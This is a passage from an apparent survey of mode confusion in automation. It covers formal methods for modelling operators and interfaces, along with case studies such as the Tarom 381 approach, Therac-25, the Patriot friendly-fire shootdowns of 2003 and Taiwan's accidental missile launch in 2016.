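| State | Command it accepts | Event the pilot sees | Event the pilot does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Switch on → On, cool | None | None |
| On, cool | Switch off → Ready | None | Warms up → On, hot |
| On, hot | Switch off → Ready | Light cuts out → Locked | None |
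| Locked | None | None | Cools down → Ready |

After the light cuts out, the marker may still be locked, or it may have cooled and become ready. The pilot sees the same events either way, but the marker accepts "switch on" only in the second case. No operator's model can be right about both cases, so no amount of training can give the pilot full control. Rushby blames most reported automation surprises on designs like this, saying that "no plausible mental model can represent [them] accurately".

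If the designer now adds a green lamp that lights when the marker has cooled, the operator's model needs three states: ready, on and locked. The pilot need not know whether the marker is cool or hot, as long as he knows that it may cut out at any time while it is on. A cool marker can't cut out, but the property allows him to expect events that can't happen. No smaller model will do, because the marker accepts a different set of commands in each of the three states.

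An algorithm can find this model by grouping the machine's states:

1. Put states in the same group if they accept the same commands.
2. If the same command or observation leads from two states in one group to different groups, split them.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to split. Each group becomes a state of the operator's model.

For the marker, step 1 is enough to find the three groups. Switching off leads from both "on" states to ready, so no group needs splitting. An internal event must never lead from one group to another, because the pilot would not know that it had happened. The algorithm detects the problem with the version that has no lamp by checking this condition. In larger machines, a state in which some observation cannot occur may fit into more than one group, and finding the smallest model can then take a longer search. Combéfis also used a learning algorithm, which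 proposes a model, checks it and uses the counterexamples to correct it.

The smallest full-control model may be larger than the experts' minimal safe model. Full control would require an A340 pilot to know the pitch and bank limits for engaging both autopilots, because a refused button press counts as a violation. The algorithm treats this refusal and a missed altitude as equally serious, whereas the experts could weigh the consequences. But the algorithm also covers combinations that the experts might forget. It could list what a pilot would need to know for full control, and the experts could then decide what he could safely do without.

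### Generating the interface from the machine

In *Pilot autopilot interaction*, Degani and Heymann distinguish two reasons why people lose track of a machine: the interface may give too little information about its status, or the user's mental model may be inadequate. They concentrate on the interface. Full control takes the displays as given, but Heymann and Degani went on to develop a method for working out what the displays have to show. It starts from the machine's state machine and a list of the states that the operator must be able to tell apart to do his job. The procedure is roughly as follows:

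1. Mark every pair of states that the operator must tell apart.
2. Mark any other pair from which the same event leads to a pair already marked, and repeat until there are no new marks.
3. Gather the states into as few sets as possible, with no marked pair inside any set, so that each event leads from one set into only one other.
4. Give each set its own indication on the display, and show every automatic change from one set to another.

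Suppose the pilot using the laser marker must know whether the light is on and whether the switch will work. The two "on" states are the only pair left unmarked, so they can share an indication and the display needs three in all. The marker goes from locked to ready by itself, so the display must show that change, and the green lamp does this. The display is correct because it never misleads the pilot about the task, and succinct because it shows nothing he does not need.

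The method still depends on an engineer's judgement in listing the states to tell apart. If the engineer listed only whether the light was on, the display could treat "ready" and "locked" alike, leaving the pilot pressing a switch that did nothing. The method also checks only what information the display contains. On Asiana 214, the annunciator had a separate indication for hold mode, so it might well have passed such a check.

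### Objections to the operator's state machine

Some psychologists doubt that people remember a machine as a set of states. People may instead remember chains of actions for reaching particular goals, such as "to stop the climb, press altitude hold". Rushby acknowledges some experimental support for this, though he thinks it may depend on how well the person understands the machine. Psychologists such as Buchner and Funke (1993) have used simple state machines to study learning in the laboratory, but a person can learn to control a state machine without remembering it as one.

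Rushby replies that the model does not have to match any particular operator, because its purpose is to force the design into a form that people can understand. If even a pilot with a perfect memory for states could not keep up with the machine, one who remembers only procedures is unlikely to do better. This is a good argument when comparing the model with the machine finds a fault, but it is weaker when the comparison finds none, because a pilot's procedure can still fail on a design that is simple as a state machine.

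Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, avoid the question by describing what the operator knows in a logic of knowledge. An operator knows something if it is true in every situation that he can't distinguish from the present one. A driver whose brake-fluid light is off knows at most that the fluid is above the critical level, and he doesn't know that either if the light can fail. Moses and Shamo require the operator's knowledge to be *sound*, meaning that what he is said to know is true, and *adequate*, meaning that he can always tell when the system is behaving wrongly. They also limit how many inferences he can make at a time, which a plain state machine does not do. But they assume that the display is good enough for the task, so they too leave out errors that occur because the pilot does not look at it.

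Another objection is that operators do not share a single model. Even the experienced pilots in the 737 simulator differed in what they knew about an excessive climb rate, so one airline's pilots need at least two models for that rule. A pilot's knowledge also changes with experience, and two pilots in the same cockpit may believe different things. Crow and colleagues planned to study this by giving each crew member a separate model, and Rushby suggested the same for a pilot and an air traffic controller. Each model is easy to check once it is written, but Rushby concedes that finding out what individual operators believe is difficult and expensive. This objection applies less to a full-control model, because it specifies what every operator would need to know.

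Hourizi and Johnson doubt that removing confusing modes would prevent many crashes, because crews perceive too little. Their doubt applies to the whole programme, and the missed annunciations in the eye-tracking studies support it, as does Asiana 214. But it is less convincing for the A320's change to open climb. To anticipate that change, a pilot would have had to combine the flap setting, the speed, the mode and an unusual altitude selection while doing something as routine as extending the flaps. Removing the transition was more practical than asking pilots to watch for it, and should prevent that surprise even for a crew who never look at the annunciator, though it does nothing for crews who lose track in other ways.

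### Tests against real pilots

Most of the formal predictions described so far concern surprises that had already happened. Rushby reports that his comparisons for the MD-88, the A320 and the 737 each exposed exactly the scenario behind the reported surprise. These results show the method can find real problems, but the modellers knew what they were looking for.

There is better evidence that the general approach is sound. In the 2017 study of how airline pilots explain unexpected events, the pilots' performance was related to their conceptions of the automation. In another study, the mode transitions that airline pilots named as difficult scored high on a measure of complexity borrowed from software engineering. Neither study tested whether comparing two state machines can predict a particular mistake.

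Researchers have also built simulated pilots and compared them with real ones. Lüdtke and Möbus (2005), in *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, tried to predict during design what misconceptions pilots would have about mode-based systems. *Learned carelessness* is the habit of skipping a check that has never made a difference, which is close to Javaux's frequential simplification. Lüdtke, Frische and Osterloh (2011), in *Validation of a Digital Human Model for Predicting Flight Crew-Aircraft Cockpit Interaction*, compared a cognitive pilot model with 16 airline pilots in a simulator, measuring where the pilots looked, for how long, and how quickly they acted and reacted. These measurements could show whether the simulated pilot looks at the annunciator as often as a real one, but not whether it has the same beliefs about the modes.

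In Palmer's MD-88 case, the crews flew first and the model came afterwards. A direct test would reverse that order. The modellers would list sequences that should mislead pilots on an unfamiliar autopilot, along with similar sequences that should not, and crews who had not seen the list would then fly both kinds in a simulator.

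## Adding aircraft motion, procedures and slips to the model

The state machines described so far represent modes, buttons and beliefs, but not the aircraft's motion. In Rushby's model of the MD-88, altitude appears only through events such as "nears the set altitude". That was enough to find the missed capture, but would not have been at Toulouse, where the danger was how far the nose tilted. The modelled pilot is also unrealistic because he may press any button at any moment, whereas real pilots mostly follow procedures and sometimes get a step wrong. Researchers have added motion, procedures and slips to their models, and each addition has increased the computing time.

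### Whether a go-around is still safe

A *hybrid system* combines modes with quantities that change continuously, such as speed and altitude. Each mode has its own equations of motion, so extending the flaps changes which equations apply. An operator who knows the current mode may still be unable to tell whether a command is safe.

Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, illustrate this with a car approaching a traffic light that turns yellow. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, the junction is 10 metres across, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Suppose he is driving at the speed limit of 24 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The car covers 36 metres before he reacts and another 72 while it brakes, so he can stop in time only if he is at least 108 metres away. If he drives on, the car covers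 96 metres before the light turns red, so it clears the junction only from 86 metres or less. Between 86 and 108 metres, the car will be in the junction on red whatever he does. A dashboard display could show him which action is safe, or that none is, but it would need his speed and distance as well as the colour of the light.

An automatic landing presents the same kind of problem. Until touchdown, the pilot can abandon the landing by pushing a lever that starts a go-around. The autothrottle applies full thrust, and the pilot partly retracts the flaps, then raises the landing gear once the aircraft is climbing. *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) examines whether a cockpit display gives the pilot enough information to land or go around safely. In its model of a large jet, the speed just before touchdown may fall to about 108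 knots, but the flap setting for the go-around requires at least 124. An aircraft at 115 knots can therefore land, but it is too slow as soon as the pilot moves the flaps to the go-around setting.

Their method, in its fuller 2008 form, works roughly as follows:

1. For each mode, write down the limits on speed, on the angles at which the aircraft flies, and on how hard it may touch down.
2. Group together the modes that the aircraft can pass through without a command from the pilot.
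3. For each group, compute the *safe set*: the combinations of speed, flight path angle and altitude from which the autopilot can keep the aircraft within its limits. The program works backwards from the states outside the limits and discards every state from which the autopilot cannot avoid them.
4. Wherever the pilot can command a change from one group to another, find where the two safe sets overlap. The change is safe only from there.
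5. Turn each region into one state of an ordinary state machine, which an engineer can compare with the display using Degani and Heymann's method.

The 2008 analysis found a region from which the aircraft could land safely but not go around safely. The aircraft must pass through that region to land, so a designer cannot forbid it. A pilot who pushes the lever there may know which mode is active and still be wrong about what the command will do.

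The 2002 model assumed that the pilot moved the flaps and pushed the lever at the same time, as standard procedure requires. When Oishi and colleagues separated the two actions, the region from which a go-around was safe grew considerably, because the pilot could let the aircraft gain speed before moving the flaps. In the model, then, following the standard procedure is the worse choice in some states. The group also reduced the full 111-state machine to a smaller one and proposed a display that crosses out any command that would take the aircraft outside its limits.

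They tested the method in a commercial flight simulator and reported that it successfully predicted problematic behaviour, but gave no numbers. They also assumed that the pilot takes in everything on the display, which the eye-tracking studies contradict.

The model also has the autopilot do all the flying while the pilot only moves levers, so it leaves out accidents like the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994, which killed 264 people. The crew were flying the approach by hand when one of them accidentally triggered the go-around mode, and the pilot's and the automation's control inputs then opposed each other. Researchers later extended the method to shared control by repeating the computation under different assumptions about how the pilot moves the controls.

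### Tarom 381 and a model with an aircraft in it

Crow and colleagues had modelled the A320's speed protection, which could switch the autopilot to open climb during a descent. A similar protection surprised the crew of Tarom flight 381, an Airbus A310 approaching Paris Orly on 24 September 1994. According to Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, the pilots disconnected the autopilot but left the autothrottle engaged, which kept commanding high thrust. They then trimmed the aircraft fully nose-up, apparently by accident, and held the nose down with the elevator. When they relaxed their push, the aircraft pitched up violently and stalled, but the crew recovered.

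Rushby wrote this paper with three other researchers, and it includes the objection that "no aircraft is present!" in his own earlier models. Those models compared the pilot's expectation with the autopilot's mode, which the pilot may not know. The pilot notices a surprise when he expects the aircraft to descend and it climbs instead.

Accurate equations of motion would have made the search too difficult, so Bass and colleagues replaced them with rough rules. One rule was that when the pitch angle is positive, the altitude cannot decrease at the next step. The model allows any values that satisfy the rules. As in Rushby's MD-88 model, this may cause false alarms but will not hide a real surprise, provided that the rules permit everything a real aircraft can do. An airliner on approach often descends with its nose slightly up, so the pitch rule holds only if "pitch" means the angle of the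 flight path, which is how the model uses it in practice.

The search used an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It lets a model checker treat speed and altitude as real numbers instead of dividing them into ranges. The modelled pilot could set an altitude, start a climb or a descent, and move the flaps. An alarm went off if the aircraft gained more than 90 feet in one step while the pilot believed it was descending.

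The first counterexample took a fraction of a second to find and was absurd. The speed jumped from 200 knots to 401 in one step, one knot over the limit, and later fell to zero. Nothing in the rules prevented this, so Bass and colleagues added a rule that speed could change by at most 10 per step, and tied altitude more closely to pitch. The next run gave this sequence, with 3,291 feet already set on the panel:

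| What happens | Autopilot mode | Speed | Speed limit | Altitude | Pilot expects to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Other | 200 | 400 | 3,000 | Stay level |
| Pilot selects a descent | Vertical speed | 201 | 400 | 2,989 | Descend |
| Pilot extends the flaps | Vertical speed | 200 | 180 | 2,988 | Descend |
| Speed protection acts | Open climb | 201 | 180 | 2,989 | Descend |
| Aircraft climbs | Open climb | 200 | 180 | 2,990 | Descend |
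| Aircraft climbs | Open climb | 190 | 180 | 3,291 | Descend |

The order of events matches the reported surprises. The last step is still unrealistic: the aircraft gains 301 feet at a pitch angle of 0.02 degrees, because the new rule sets a minimum climb for each pitch angle but no maximum. Bass and colleagues acknowledged that the pitch values were implausible and said that more rules could correct them. They had also chosen the speed limits somewhat arbitrarily. The run therefore shows that the aircraft can climb when the pilot does not expect it to, but not how steeply it would climb.

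They planned to use such sequences to decide what to try in an accurate simulation. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby combined model checking with simulation on the Tarom case in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013). Their fuller account, *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (2014), reported that both methods had found the surprise and that the simulation had also found others in the same flight logic. Although a simulation tries only one run at a time, it probably found more because it contained more of the aircraft, while the exhaustive search covered only what the modeller put in and tested only the property he wrote down.

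### Checking a procedure together with the machine

An operator can understand a machine's modes and still find that his procedure does not work. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes a case that Bredereke found in a telephone system. A caller knows she can put one person on hold while she speaks to another. She puts a friend on hold, calls the emergency number for advice about him, and then tries to put the emergency operator on hold to pass the advice on. The phone does not let her, because its designers did not want emergency calls put on hold.

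To find such problems systematically, an engineer can write the procedure as a *task model*, a hierarchy that breaks each activity into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a pedal. Conditions determine when an activity can begin and when it is finished, and other markings show whether its parts must happen in a fixed order. Bolton, Bass and their colleagues developed a language for these models, called the Enhanced Operator Function Model, and a program that translates them for SAL, the set of model checkers used in the A320 study. The model checker then searches the combined behavior of the procedure and the machine.

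One of their examples is a driver on a highway with a traffic light at the end. The task model contains three activities:

- Drive at the chosen speed, using the pedals or the cruise control.
- Avoid a car merging from the side, by speeding up or slowing down.
- Respond to the traffic light, depending on its colour and distance.

The property is that the following is never true in any reachable state:

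at the intersection ∧ light is red ∧ car is not stopped

The model checker found a counterexample. The driver reaches his chosen speed and switches on the cruise control. When the other car merges, he accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed. He then takes his foot off the gas pedal for a red light, and the car slows to the cruise speed and holds it through the intersection.

This is very close to what happened to Degani on his exit ramp. Degani had forgotten about the cruise control, but the model does not represent the driver's beliefs, so the search cannot show whether the driver was confused. As Bolton and colleagues point out, it does find the accident itself, whereas the searches for confusing mode changes find only conditions that might lead to one. Finding the accident requires a model that includes the road, the traffic and the light as well as the cruise control.

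Researchers have applied task models to other kinds of work. Bolton and Bass checked how pilots use the checklist before landing, and Paternò and Santoro modelled several controllers managing traffic on a runway. Gunter and colleagues modelled a handheld device that hospital staff use to identify patients and equipment. They added protection to its software so that staff who followed the procedure could never record corrupted data.

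### Generating slips automatically

These models assume that the operator carries out the procedure correctly. An engineer can add mistakes by hand, but must guess which ones are dangerous. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu developed a method that adds them automatically. In their method, the operator can skip, repeat or replace any action in the task model. The engineer sets the maximum number of slips. If the maximum is one and the search finds no violation, no single slip of these kinds can break the property in the model.

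A low maximum number of slips keeps the search manageable. Suppose a procedure has ten actions, and the operator may skip each one, repeat it or do one of the other nine instead. This gives 11 possible slips per action, so there are 110 ways to make one slip, 5,445 ways to make two and 159,720 ways to make three. The search has to combine each of these with every state the machine could be in at the time.

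They tried the method on a radiation therapy machine. In 1986, an operator of one such machine, a Therac-25 in Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software registered only part of the correction, and the machine gave the patient a massive overdose. The same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, and both died.

In the therapy machine model, the search found a problem caused by a generated slip, and the researchers showed that a design change prevented it. The Therac-25 accidents were already famous, so this is weaker evidence than finding a fault nobody had suspected. But the researchers did not have to choose the slip, which is an advantage over Rushby's MD-88 model, where he had to add the forgetful pilot himself.

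Bolton and Bass also developed a version for lapses of attention. It alters the conditions in the task model so that the operator misjudges whether an activity is due or already finished. They used it to find problems with a pump that delivers painkillers.

Neither version explains why the operator slips. *Cognitive models* are meant to explain this by representing his goals and the rules by which he chooses actions. Curzon and colleagues modelled a cash machine customer whose main goal is to get money and whose secondary goals include getting his card back. Getting the cash completes his main goal, so he may walk away without the card. This error followed from the rules, without anyone inserting it. The researchers changed the machine to return the card before the cash, and showed with a theorem prover that this removed the problem. Such models are harder to build than task models, and when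 Bolton and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had compared how well the two approaches scale.

### What the larger models cost

Bolton and Bass ran into the limits of model checking on a patient-controlled analgesia pump, which gives a hospital patient painkiller on request, within limits that a nurse programs. If a pump requires the nurse to enter three-digit numbers for the dose, the minimum wait between doses and the hourly limit, each number has 1,000 possible values, and together they have a billion combinations. If the pump also has 50 screens, and any screen can appear with any combination, the model has 50 billion states even without alarms or the patient.

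If the property depends only on whether each number matches the prescription, an engineer can shrink the model by replacing each number with "right" or "wrong", which leaves eight combinations. But the model then treats a dose that is slightly too large the same as one that is ten times too large.

In the first phase of Bolton and Bass's project, the model contained the pump's automation, its interface and the nurse's goal, and the modelled nurse could press any button at any time. These models were too large for the model checker to verify, and the revisions that made them smaller also changed what the project could show. In the second phase, Bolton and Bass replaced the unconstrained nurse with a task model of correct programming. This limited the model's complexity, presumably because a nurse who follows the procedure reaches fewer of the pump's states, but verification took longer. It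 also removed the unexpected button presses that an engineer might most want to test. Generating slips puts some of them back.

Checking the interface alone is much more manageable. Campos and Harrison, who developed a tool for this purpose, modelled an infusion pump and checked whether the top line of its screen always showed one of three messages while it delivered medicine. It did not, because pressing a function key could replace the message during delivery. On a syringe pump with 54 interface states, they also checked that a user could always get from any state to any other. This took 2,862 properties, one for each ordered pair of different states, and all of them held.

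Continuous quantities require even more computation. The safe sets for the automatic landing involved only speed, flight path angle and altitude, and the finer computations took up to a day. If the program divided each quantity into 100 steps, the grid would have a million points. A fourth quantity would multiply the work by at least 100, turning a day into more than three months, and a fifth would bring it to 27 years. A full model of an aircraft's motion has twelve quantities: three for its position, three for its orientation, and six for how fast these are changing. Bass and colleagues wrote that formal methods could seldom handle more than five continuous variables, and the 2013 review put the limit at about six.

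Bolton and colleagues concluded that formal verification does not scale as well as simulation, and that growth in the number of states would probably continue to limit model checking even as the tools improved. Theorem proving avoids this limit in principle, but because an expert guides the proof, it is less likely to reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. The review's most practical suggestion is to search a rough model exhaustively and then have people try the flagged sequences in a simulator. Because people will test those sequences, the model can leave out more detail, which makes it easier to check.

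In a lecture three years later, Rushby (2016) still called the formal analysis of hybrid systems "notoriously hard". By 2020, Byrnes and Sturton could use dReach to check the speeds and positions of a confused driver's car and the cars ahead of and behind it. Published work on mode confusion is a poor guide to what the tools of 2026 can handle, because researchers kept returning to the same small examples. The Airbus speed protection was the test case in 2000, 2011, 2013 and 2014. For a search that lists states one by one, a computer a thousand times more powerful can handle only about ten more two-position settings, so engineers usually gain more by finding details they can safely leave out of the model.

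## Weapons whose modes decide who may fire

An autopilot in the wrong mode flies the aircraft along the wrong path, but the crew usually have some time to notice and correct it. In a missile battery, the wrong mode can turn an order to prepare into a launch. The F-16's gun fired because Balzano squeezed the trigger, but an air defence system can fire without anyone pulling a trigger.

### The settings that carry engagement authority

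In U.S. forces, engagement authority belongs to the joint force commander, who runs the campaign and may delegate it. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), its manual on air and missile defence, an area air defence commander usually controls the fire of every service's units, and typically also commands the campaign's air forces. Army officers therefore command the Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile units without necessarily having the authority to decide that they fire. Whether a missile leaves the launcher depends on several settings together:

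| Setting | Positions | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons control status | Hold, tight, free | Which targets a unit may fire at. Under hold, it fires only in self-defence or when ordered; under tight, only at targets identified as hostile; under free, at anything not positively identified as friendly |
| Mode of control | Centralised, decentralised, autonomous | Whether a higher headquarters must approve each shot, steps in only when it sees a problem, or is out of contact |
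| Engagement mode | Semi-automatic, automatic | Whether the weapon waits for a human order or fires unless a human stops it |
| Launcher status | Standby, ready | Whether a missile can leave the launcher |
| Configuration | Training, live | Whether a launch command simulates a launch or causes one |

The first two are orders and the other three are settings of the equipment. Confusion is possible when the orders and the settings disagree. An order restricting fire restrains a battery in automatic mode only if the crew or the software turns that order into a setting. A commander can believe that a decision to fire still needs his approval while the equipment is set to fire without it.

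Commanders may also apply different weapons control statuses to helicopters and ballistic missiles, and different headquarters may approve shots at each. The Army's manual recommends judging ballistic missiles by their trajectory and generally treats them as hostile. So when a radar system labels a *track* (its record of a moving object) as a ballistic missile, the label also determines which rules apply and how much time anyone has to object.

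The terms themselves can also cause confusion. The U.S. Army uses "hold" in the names of three different controls. *Weapons hold* is the most restrictive control status. *Hold fire* is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if possible, to prevent missiles in flight from hitting. *Engage hold* stops a Patriot in automatic mode from engaging one particular target, but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Autonomous" can also mislead, because it means that a unit has lost all contact with higher headquarters and its commander has taken full responsibility. An autonomous battery may still have a person approving every shot, and a battery under central control may be in automatic mode.

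### Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's doctrines

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, heard this from a contractor's engineer. Once Safeguard's operators had approved the start of an engagement, its computer did almost everything else. That was reasonable when nearly anything in view would be an incoming warhead, but Patriot watches lower, more crowded airspace, where friendly aircraft fly among the targets.

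Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's choice of targets while leaving the rest of the work to it. The Army at first agreed that the mode was unsuitable, and when it fielded Patriot in 1984 its guidance was to avoid the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Patriot crews had to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles too quickly for semi-automatic operation, so they used the automatic mode, and the Army came out of the war confident in it.

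The U.S. Navy's Aegis, a ship-based air defence system, divides the work more finely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two systems. An Aegis crew can activate *doctrines*, each a set of rules for one task, separately or together. One doctrine sends an electronic query to aircraft in a chosen area, asking them to identify themselves as friendly. Another assigns each track an identity, and a third removes tracks that look like clutter. The "Auto SM" doctrine points out threats for the crew to engage by hand. Under "Auto-Special", the system fires at threats that meet set parameters unless somebody stops it.

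The contrast with Patriot is smaller than these names suggest. Patriot also has a separate mode for identifying tracks automatically, and its automatic engagement mode also applies set parameters. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the systems function very similarly and that the services differ in how they govern them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, whereas the Navy's staffing and training favour human decisions. Both assessments could be right, because Hawley's concerns what an operator can do once the automatic mode is on. But even Patriot's automatic mode wasn't strictly all or none in 2003, because crews could use it specifically for ballistic missiles.

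Finer settings also give the crew more to remember. With three identification doctrines that a crew can switch on or off separately, there are eight combinations even before anyone decides how the ship will fire, and a sailor coming on watch has to know which one is in force. An all-or-none mode is easier to remember but gives its operators less control. A preference for human decisions does not always prevent disasters. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis data on the aircraft were correct, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft when it was a climbing civilian one. The crew misread the display under stress, and no mode was involved.

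### The first Patriot shootdown of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. It could defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar. Over 30 days, its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in airspace that coalition aircraft used for about 41,000 flights. They also shot down two friendly aircraft. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and fired on it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by U.S. Patriot units, so the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the total.

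The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had queried the aircraft electronically and received no friendly reply, probably because a fault had disabled its transponder. The battery was also operating autonomously, in the Army's sense, because some of its communications equipment had not arrived.

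The Tornado was probably not a case of mode confusion. On the British account, the crew meant to fire and were wrong about the target. This is consistent with Kahn and colleagues, who write that in some of the 2003 incidents, which they do not name, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track. If the Tornado was one of them, a person formally held engagement authority but used it to accept the computer's label. Hawley similarly thinks that an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is poorly trained.

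### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a person to check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode with their launchers in standby, so the system could track and select targets but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This kept the speed of the automatic mode.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, happened under this arrangement. Hawley's account of it runs as follows:

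1. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, with their launchers in standby.
2. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was none. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars.
3. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
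4. The first launcher available fired at the false track.
5. The missile was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. It looked for a ballistic missile and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Hawley, the director only wanted the launchers prepared in case he decided to engage. In semi-automatic mode, his order would have prepared them, and the system would have waited for a second order before firing. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order was in effect an order to fire. This closely fits the definition of a mode error, except that the director was giving orders by voice to people at other consoles, and the mode was a setting of their equipment. A pilot who misses a change of autopilot mode at least has the annunciator in front of him.

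Hawley suggests that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush that a ready launcher would fire in that mode. Both are mode confusion. A better display or briefing might have helped if he did not know the mode, but if he knew and forgot, the fault lies more with an arrangement that gave a familiar order a new and deadly effect.

Making a weapon ready is normally a step before the decision to fire, but the standby safeguard turned it into the decision, so anyone who used "ready" in its ordinary sense would launch a missile. In the terms of Leveson's catalogue, firing was an unintended side effect of a command about something else. The Army's 2020 manual has a separate order, "cover", which tells a unit to take up a posture from which it can engage. That is close to what the director wanted, but to be sure that a battery in automatic mode would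 not fire, he would also have needed something like "engage hold". An officer gives that order only if he remembers that the battery is in automatic mode.

An Army board of inquiry later recommended a general officer reprimand for the director because he had not terminated the engagement after the launch, when the board believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding an obvious example of hindsight bias. He wrote that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and that their commanders had encouraged them to believe the system was reliable.

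His objection is strong. In automatic mode, the human's remaining job is to stop a bad shot. A director who does not realise that the batteries are in automatic mode does not know he has this job until a missile is in the air. He then has to work out what happened, doubt a track that his training told him to trust, and order an abort, all within the missile's flight time. The board may still have been right that the evidence was on his screen, but the reprimand would not have changed the arrangement that caught him out.

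Hawley's two reports differ on what the radar was tracking. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which implies that the radar was tracking the aircraft. In 2017 he wrote that the track was false and that the missile came across the aircraft by chance. The difference matters for repairing the radar software, since a better classifier would not help if the tracked object did not exist. It matters less for the director's order, which would have released a missile in either case.

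It is harder to settle how much the mode confusion contributed. The shootdown would not have happened without the false track, and Hawley more broadly blamed too much trust in the automation and too little training. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training did not cover this. The public account of what the director intended also comes from Hawley, who was not there. He did have unusually good access, since his team read the boards' reports and interviewed people who knew the cases. The Defense Science Board was more cautious, finding that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

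### Taking the authority away

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for this, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so no one was harmed as a result. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

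This remedy changes who may approve a shot, but it does not by itself change what the equipment will do. A battery left in automatic mode with its launchers ready would still fire at a qualifying track, whoever officially held the authority. The new rule makes confusion less likely because an officer without authority has less reason to bring launchers to ready, but it works only while the settings match the rule.

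The Defense Science Board judged that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It also recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training. Hawley credits the Army with adding oversight to the chain of decisions and teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But he reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when a test departed from its script.

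### Taiwan's accidental launch

Confusing training mode with combat mode has also caused a death. On 1 July 2016, the crew of a small Taiwanese warship moored at the Zuoying naval base were preparing for an inspection. A petty officer was rehearsing the launch procedure for the Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, when one launched. It flew about 75 kilometres and went through a Taiwanese fishing boat near the Penghu islands. The warhead did not explode, but the missile killed the boat's captain and injured three other people.

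The weapon system was in combat mode when it should have been in training mode. The navy first said that the petty officer had chosen the wrong mode while working unsupervised. Prosecutors later said that the more senior petty officer supervising him had set combat mode and then left the room.

On the first version, the operator slipped while selecting a mode and did not notice. A clearer selector or a second person's check might have caught the slip. On the later version, he made a plain mode error. Somebody else had left the system in a mode he did not expect, and he carried out a rehearsal that would have been harmless in the mode he expected. He needed an unmistakable indication of the current mode at the moment of launching, and no improvement to the selector would have helped him.

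Training modes are difficult to design because a useful rehearsal feels like the real procedure, with the same console and the same steps. That similarity removes the cues that would warn an operator that the weapon is live. A physical barrier avoids this conflict. If the crew must disconnect the missile before the console will enter training mode, and must reconnect it in a separate step, they cannot launch it during a rehearsal even if they are wrong about the mode.

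### A GPS receiver and a Eurofighter

The evidence for mode confusion is weaker in two other cases. On 5 December 2001, an American air controller with a Special Forces team near Kandahar, Afghanistan, called for a strike on a Taliban position. A B-52 instead dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on the team, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies, and slightly injuring Hamid Karzai, the country's next leader.

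The following March, an anonymous defence official told the press that the controller had used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the target's coordinates and had then changed its battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position, which the controller mistook for the target's and passed on.

This explanation rests on one unnamed official. If it is right, the same screen could show either the enemy's position or the user's, and replacing a battery switched it from the first to the second. That resembles an indirect mode change. The bomber's crew could not have noticed, because the coordinates were valid. The receiver could also be described as having lost a stored number, with no mode involved. Under either description, the fix is for the receiver to show no coordinates after a restart until the user asks for them, or to label its own position as such.

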